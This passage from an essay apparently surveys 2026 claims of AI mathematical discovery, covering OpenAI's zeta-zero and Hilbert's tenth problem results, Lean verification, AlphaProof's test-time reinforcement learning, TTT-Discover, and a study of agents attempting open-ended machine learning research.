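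The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The interesting zeros lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none has one below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver along each edge of the strip, which gets thinner farther from the real axis. The new result means that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰ that is about 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich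 saying that a person who proved this would get an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent of the results. A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this for the whole collection. The zeta result is easier to trust than most because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the zeta function, and because someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

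The unformalised papers are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error in one affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and it revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. In *Slopocalypse*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained that some of the proofs were wrong and questioned how far people should trust the Lean checks too. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But Epoch credits the release with solving many of Bloom's 68 problems.

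OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. If OpenAI's account is correct, a model with fixed weights produced these solutions without human guidance. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results and has not released the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT therefore advises treating the claim as unverified until others can repeat the results. The zeta result is the most impressive in the collection, but it provides little evidence of what a fixed model can do alone, because it did not come from the standard procedure and OpenAI has not explained what it did instead.

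Unpublished work can also influence a solution. In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that the final proof used a similar method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said that the model had solved an earlier stage of the problem with a totally different method. Whoever is right, searching the published literature is not enough to establish that a model found an idea by itself.

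### Training on the problem itself

Other systems change their weights while they work on a problem, as the winning entries in the ARC Prize did with puzzles. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this with proofs in Lean. It first learns from a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems that a language model has translated into Lean. A network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how promising the position is, much as AlphaZero does in Go. A search program explores the proposals, and Lean rejects any invalid step. The system trains the network on each proof or disproof it completes.

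If AlphaProof can't solve a problem this way, it uses test-time reinforcement learning:

1. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases, simpler versions and generalisations.
2. The network attempts the variants along with the original, and Lean checks its work.
3. Training on the successful proofs changes the network's weights, so that it becomes a specialist in this kind of problem.
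4. The cycle repeats until the network proves the original or the computing budget runs out.

Variants of a problem give the network something to learn from when it always fails at the original. For example, a network that cannot prove a statement about every whole number n may be able to prove it for n = 1 and for even n, and it may learn steps from those proofs that it needs for the general one.

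AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. It took up to three days on some of them, far longer than the contest allows. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Thomas Hubert and colleagues compared training the network on the problem with searching while the network stayed frozen. Training solved more problems from past Olympiads and from the undergraduate Putnam contest. But it also used much more computation, and the frozen network solved more problems when it searched for longer, so the comparison does not show that the frozen network was incapable of solving the extra problems.

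*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, presents TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on a single problem whose solutions a program can score. One of the paper's problems, also from Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups A and B so that no difference a − b occurs too often. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences. For large n, the most common difference occurs about 0.38n times in the best split, but nobody knows the exact figure. A better construction lowers the known upper limit on that figure.

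The system starts with an openly available language model, gpt-oss-120b, and an archive of attempted solutions. It repeatedly picks a promising attempt from the archive, has the model write code to improve on it, and scores the results. It then adds the new attempts to the archive and updates a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. At the end, researchers keep the best solution and no longer need the specialised model.

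The update differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because one excellent solution is worth more than a good average. Instead of comparing each reward rᵢ with the group's average, it gives attempt i the weight

exp(βrᵢ) / (average of exp(βr)) − 1,

where a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2. The ordinary method gives them weights of −1, 0, 0 and 1, so it leaves the two middling attempts alone. With β = 2, the weights are −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and 2.10. The model now moves away from the middling attempts as well and much more strongly towards the best one.

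Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave a frozen copy of the same model as many attempts as the training run had used, and its best solutions were worse than the trained model's. On a task of writing fast code for graphics processors, the frozen model did worse even with the archive. This is a cleaner comparison than AlphaProof's because it isolates the effect of changing the weights, and the result is what Byrnes would predict. But the gain on the Erdős problem was tiny, and the method needs a score that rises gradually, so it can't learn from proofs graded only as right or wrong.

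Astra solved more important problems with its weights frozen than TTT-Discover did by training on each problem. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but Astra's results do show that a model can solve a hard problem without training on it. Nobody has published a comparison in which a model as strong as Astra attempts the same open problems both with frozen weights and with training.

AlphaProof and TTT-Discover are not the sort of continual learner that Byrnes describes, because each specializes in one problem and does not carry what it has learned to the next.

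### New concepts or new combinations

Byrnes doubts that language models can invent useful new concepts, and he discounted an earlier mathematical system because it needed a program to check its proofs. The August results weaken the second objection. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's account that the model wrote its Lean proofs only after it had found the arguments. The tokens it used to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. But earlier training on checkable problems, which did depend on a checker, probably helped the model learn to find such arguments.

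Mathematicians have had mixed reactions to the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in the October papers and expects that mathematicians who understood them could use them for all sorts of new things. When he wrote this, hardly anybody had read more than a few of the papers.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, which replaces a smooth geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about long-run averages. The model used this trick to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. His account supports both sides of the question, because the model took the central trick from the literature but found a use for it that Sauer, an expert on the trick, had not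 seen.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen gives a similar account of one of the August results. The problem concerns games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. If they can't always win a single round, their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once, and the problem is to determine how quickly. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. The new proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that he thinks specialists in two neighbouring fields probably knew collectively. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress.

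Even the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though Leech and colleagues say it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes.

These examples suggest that the models are best at connecting methods that no single person had connected. A model trained on nearly everything written has an advantage at this, which fits the special-case view. This is a nontrivial form of creativity, since much of human mathematics also consists of connecting existing methods. But none of the three accounts describes a new concept like the matrix or the eigenvector, which gave mathematicians a new kind of object to think about and made later concepts possible.

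The choice of problems may partly explain this. Someone had already stated each one in existing terms, and a solver gets no credit for introducing a new concept unless it helps to answer the question. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly note that their test measures the ability to solve problems rather than find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A model did discover a crucial statement in the Erdős–Sós proof, the inequality, but the final goal was already fixed.

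Byrnes's larger claim is about building on discoveries over a long time, and the October release contains slight evidence against it. One paper concerns a version of David Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm could decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They could not extend the proof to fractions because they had no suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. The model's 62-page argument does not need such a definition. It depends on two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues count four papers that cite the zeta result.

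So the model's discoveries can support further discoveries, at least two levels deep. But the two supporting results were unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI has not said whether the model chose to build on them or staff supplied them. Two levels are also few compared with a century of mathematics. A stronger test would be whether mathematicians use a definition from one of these papers on questions unrelated to the original problem. That will take years to find out, as it usually does for human work.

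### Research without a checker

Most research questions are less precise than a conjecture, and no program can check the answers. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, comes slightly closer to testing models on such questions. Mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, and four AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary language. Thirty expert referees marked the 39 submissions without knowing their source, judging novelty, explanation and citations as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. So models can produce proofs that satisfy human experts, though here too people had chosen the questions and knew that they had answers.

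In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents could not have read the papers, and they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. They did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

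We would expect this if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly improves checkable skills. An agent quickly finds out whether its code runs, but it gets no such signal about whether an experiment bears on the question, whether a weak result is worth pursuing, or whether a conclusion is interesting enough to publish. People usually acquire that judgement over years of work with colleagues and supervisors, the kind of experience Patel thinks models will find hardest to learn from. Byrnes would add that an agent can't accumulate it if it starts afresh on each project.

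Two cases are very few, though, and the judges were not neutral because they had written the original papers. They had already decided how to approach their questions, so they may have undervalued a different approach. Researchers also reject a great deal of human work, and the study would be more informative if human newcomers had attempted the same questions in the same amount of time. A blind comparison, in which referees read papers by agents and by people without knowing which were which, would address both problems.

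The models in the study were also weaker than Astra, and Sol had solved none of Bloom's 68 problems. If newer models did no better on open-ended questions despite their large improvement in mathematics, this would be much stronger evidence that the two abilities are separate. If they did better, the rejections would look more like the early failures on blocks world, which longer reasoning largely overcame.
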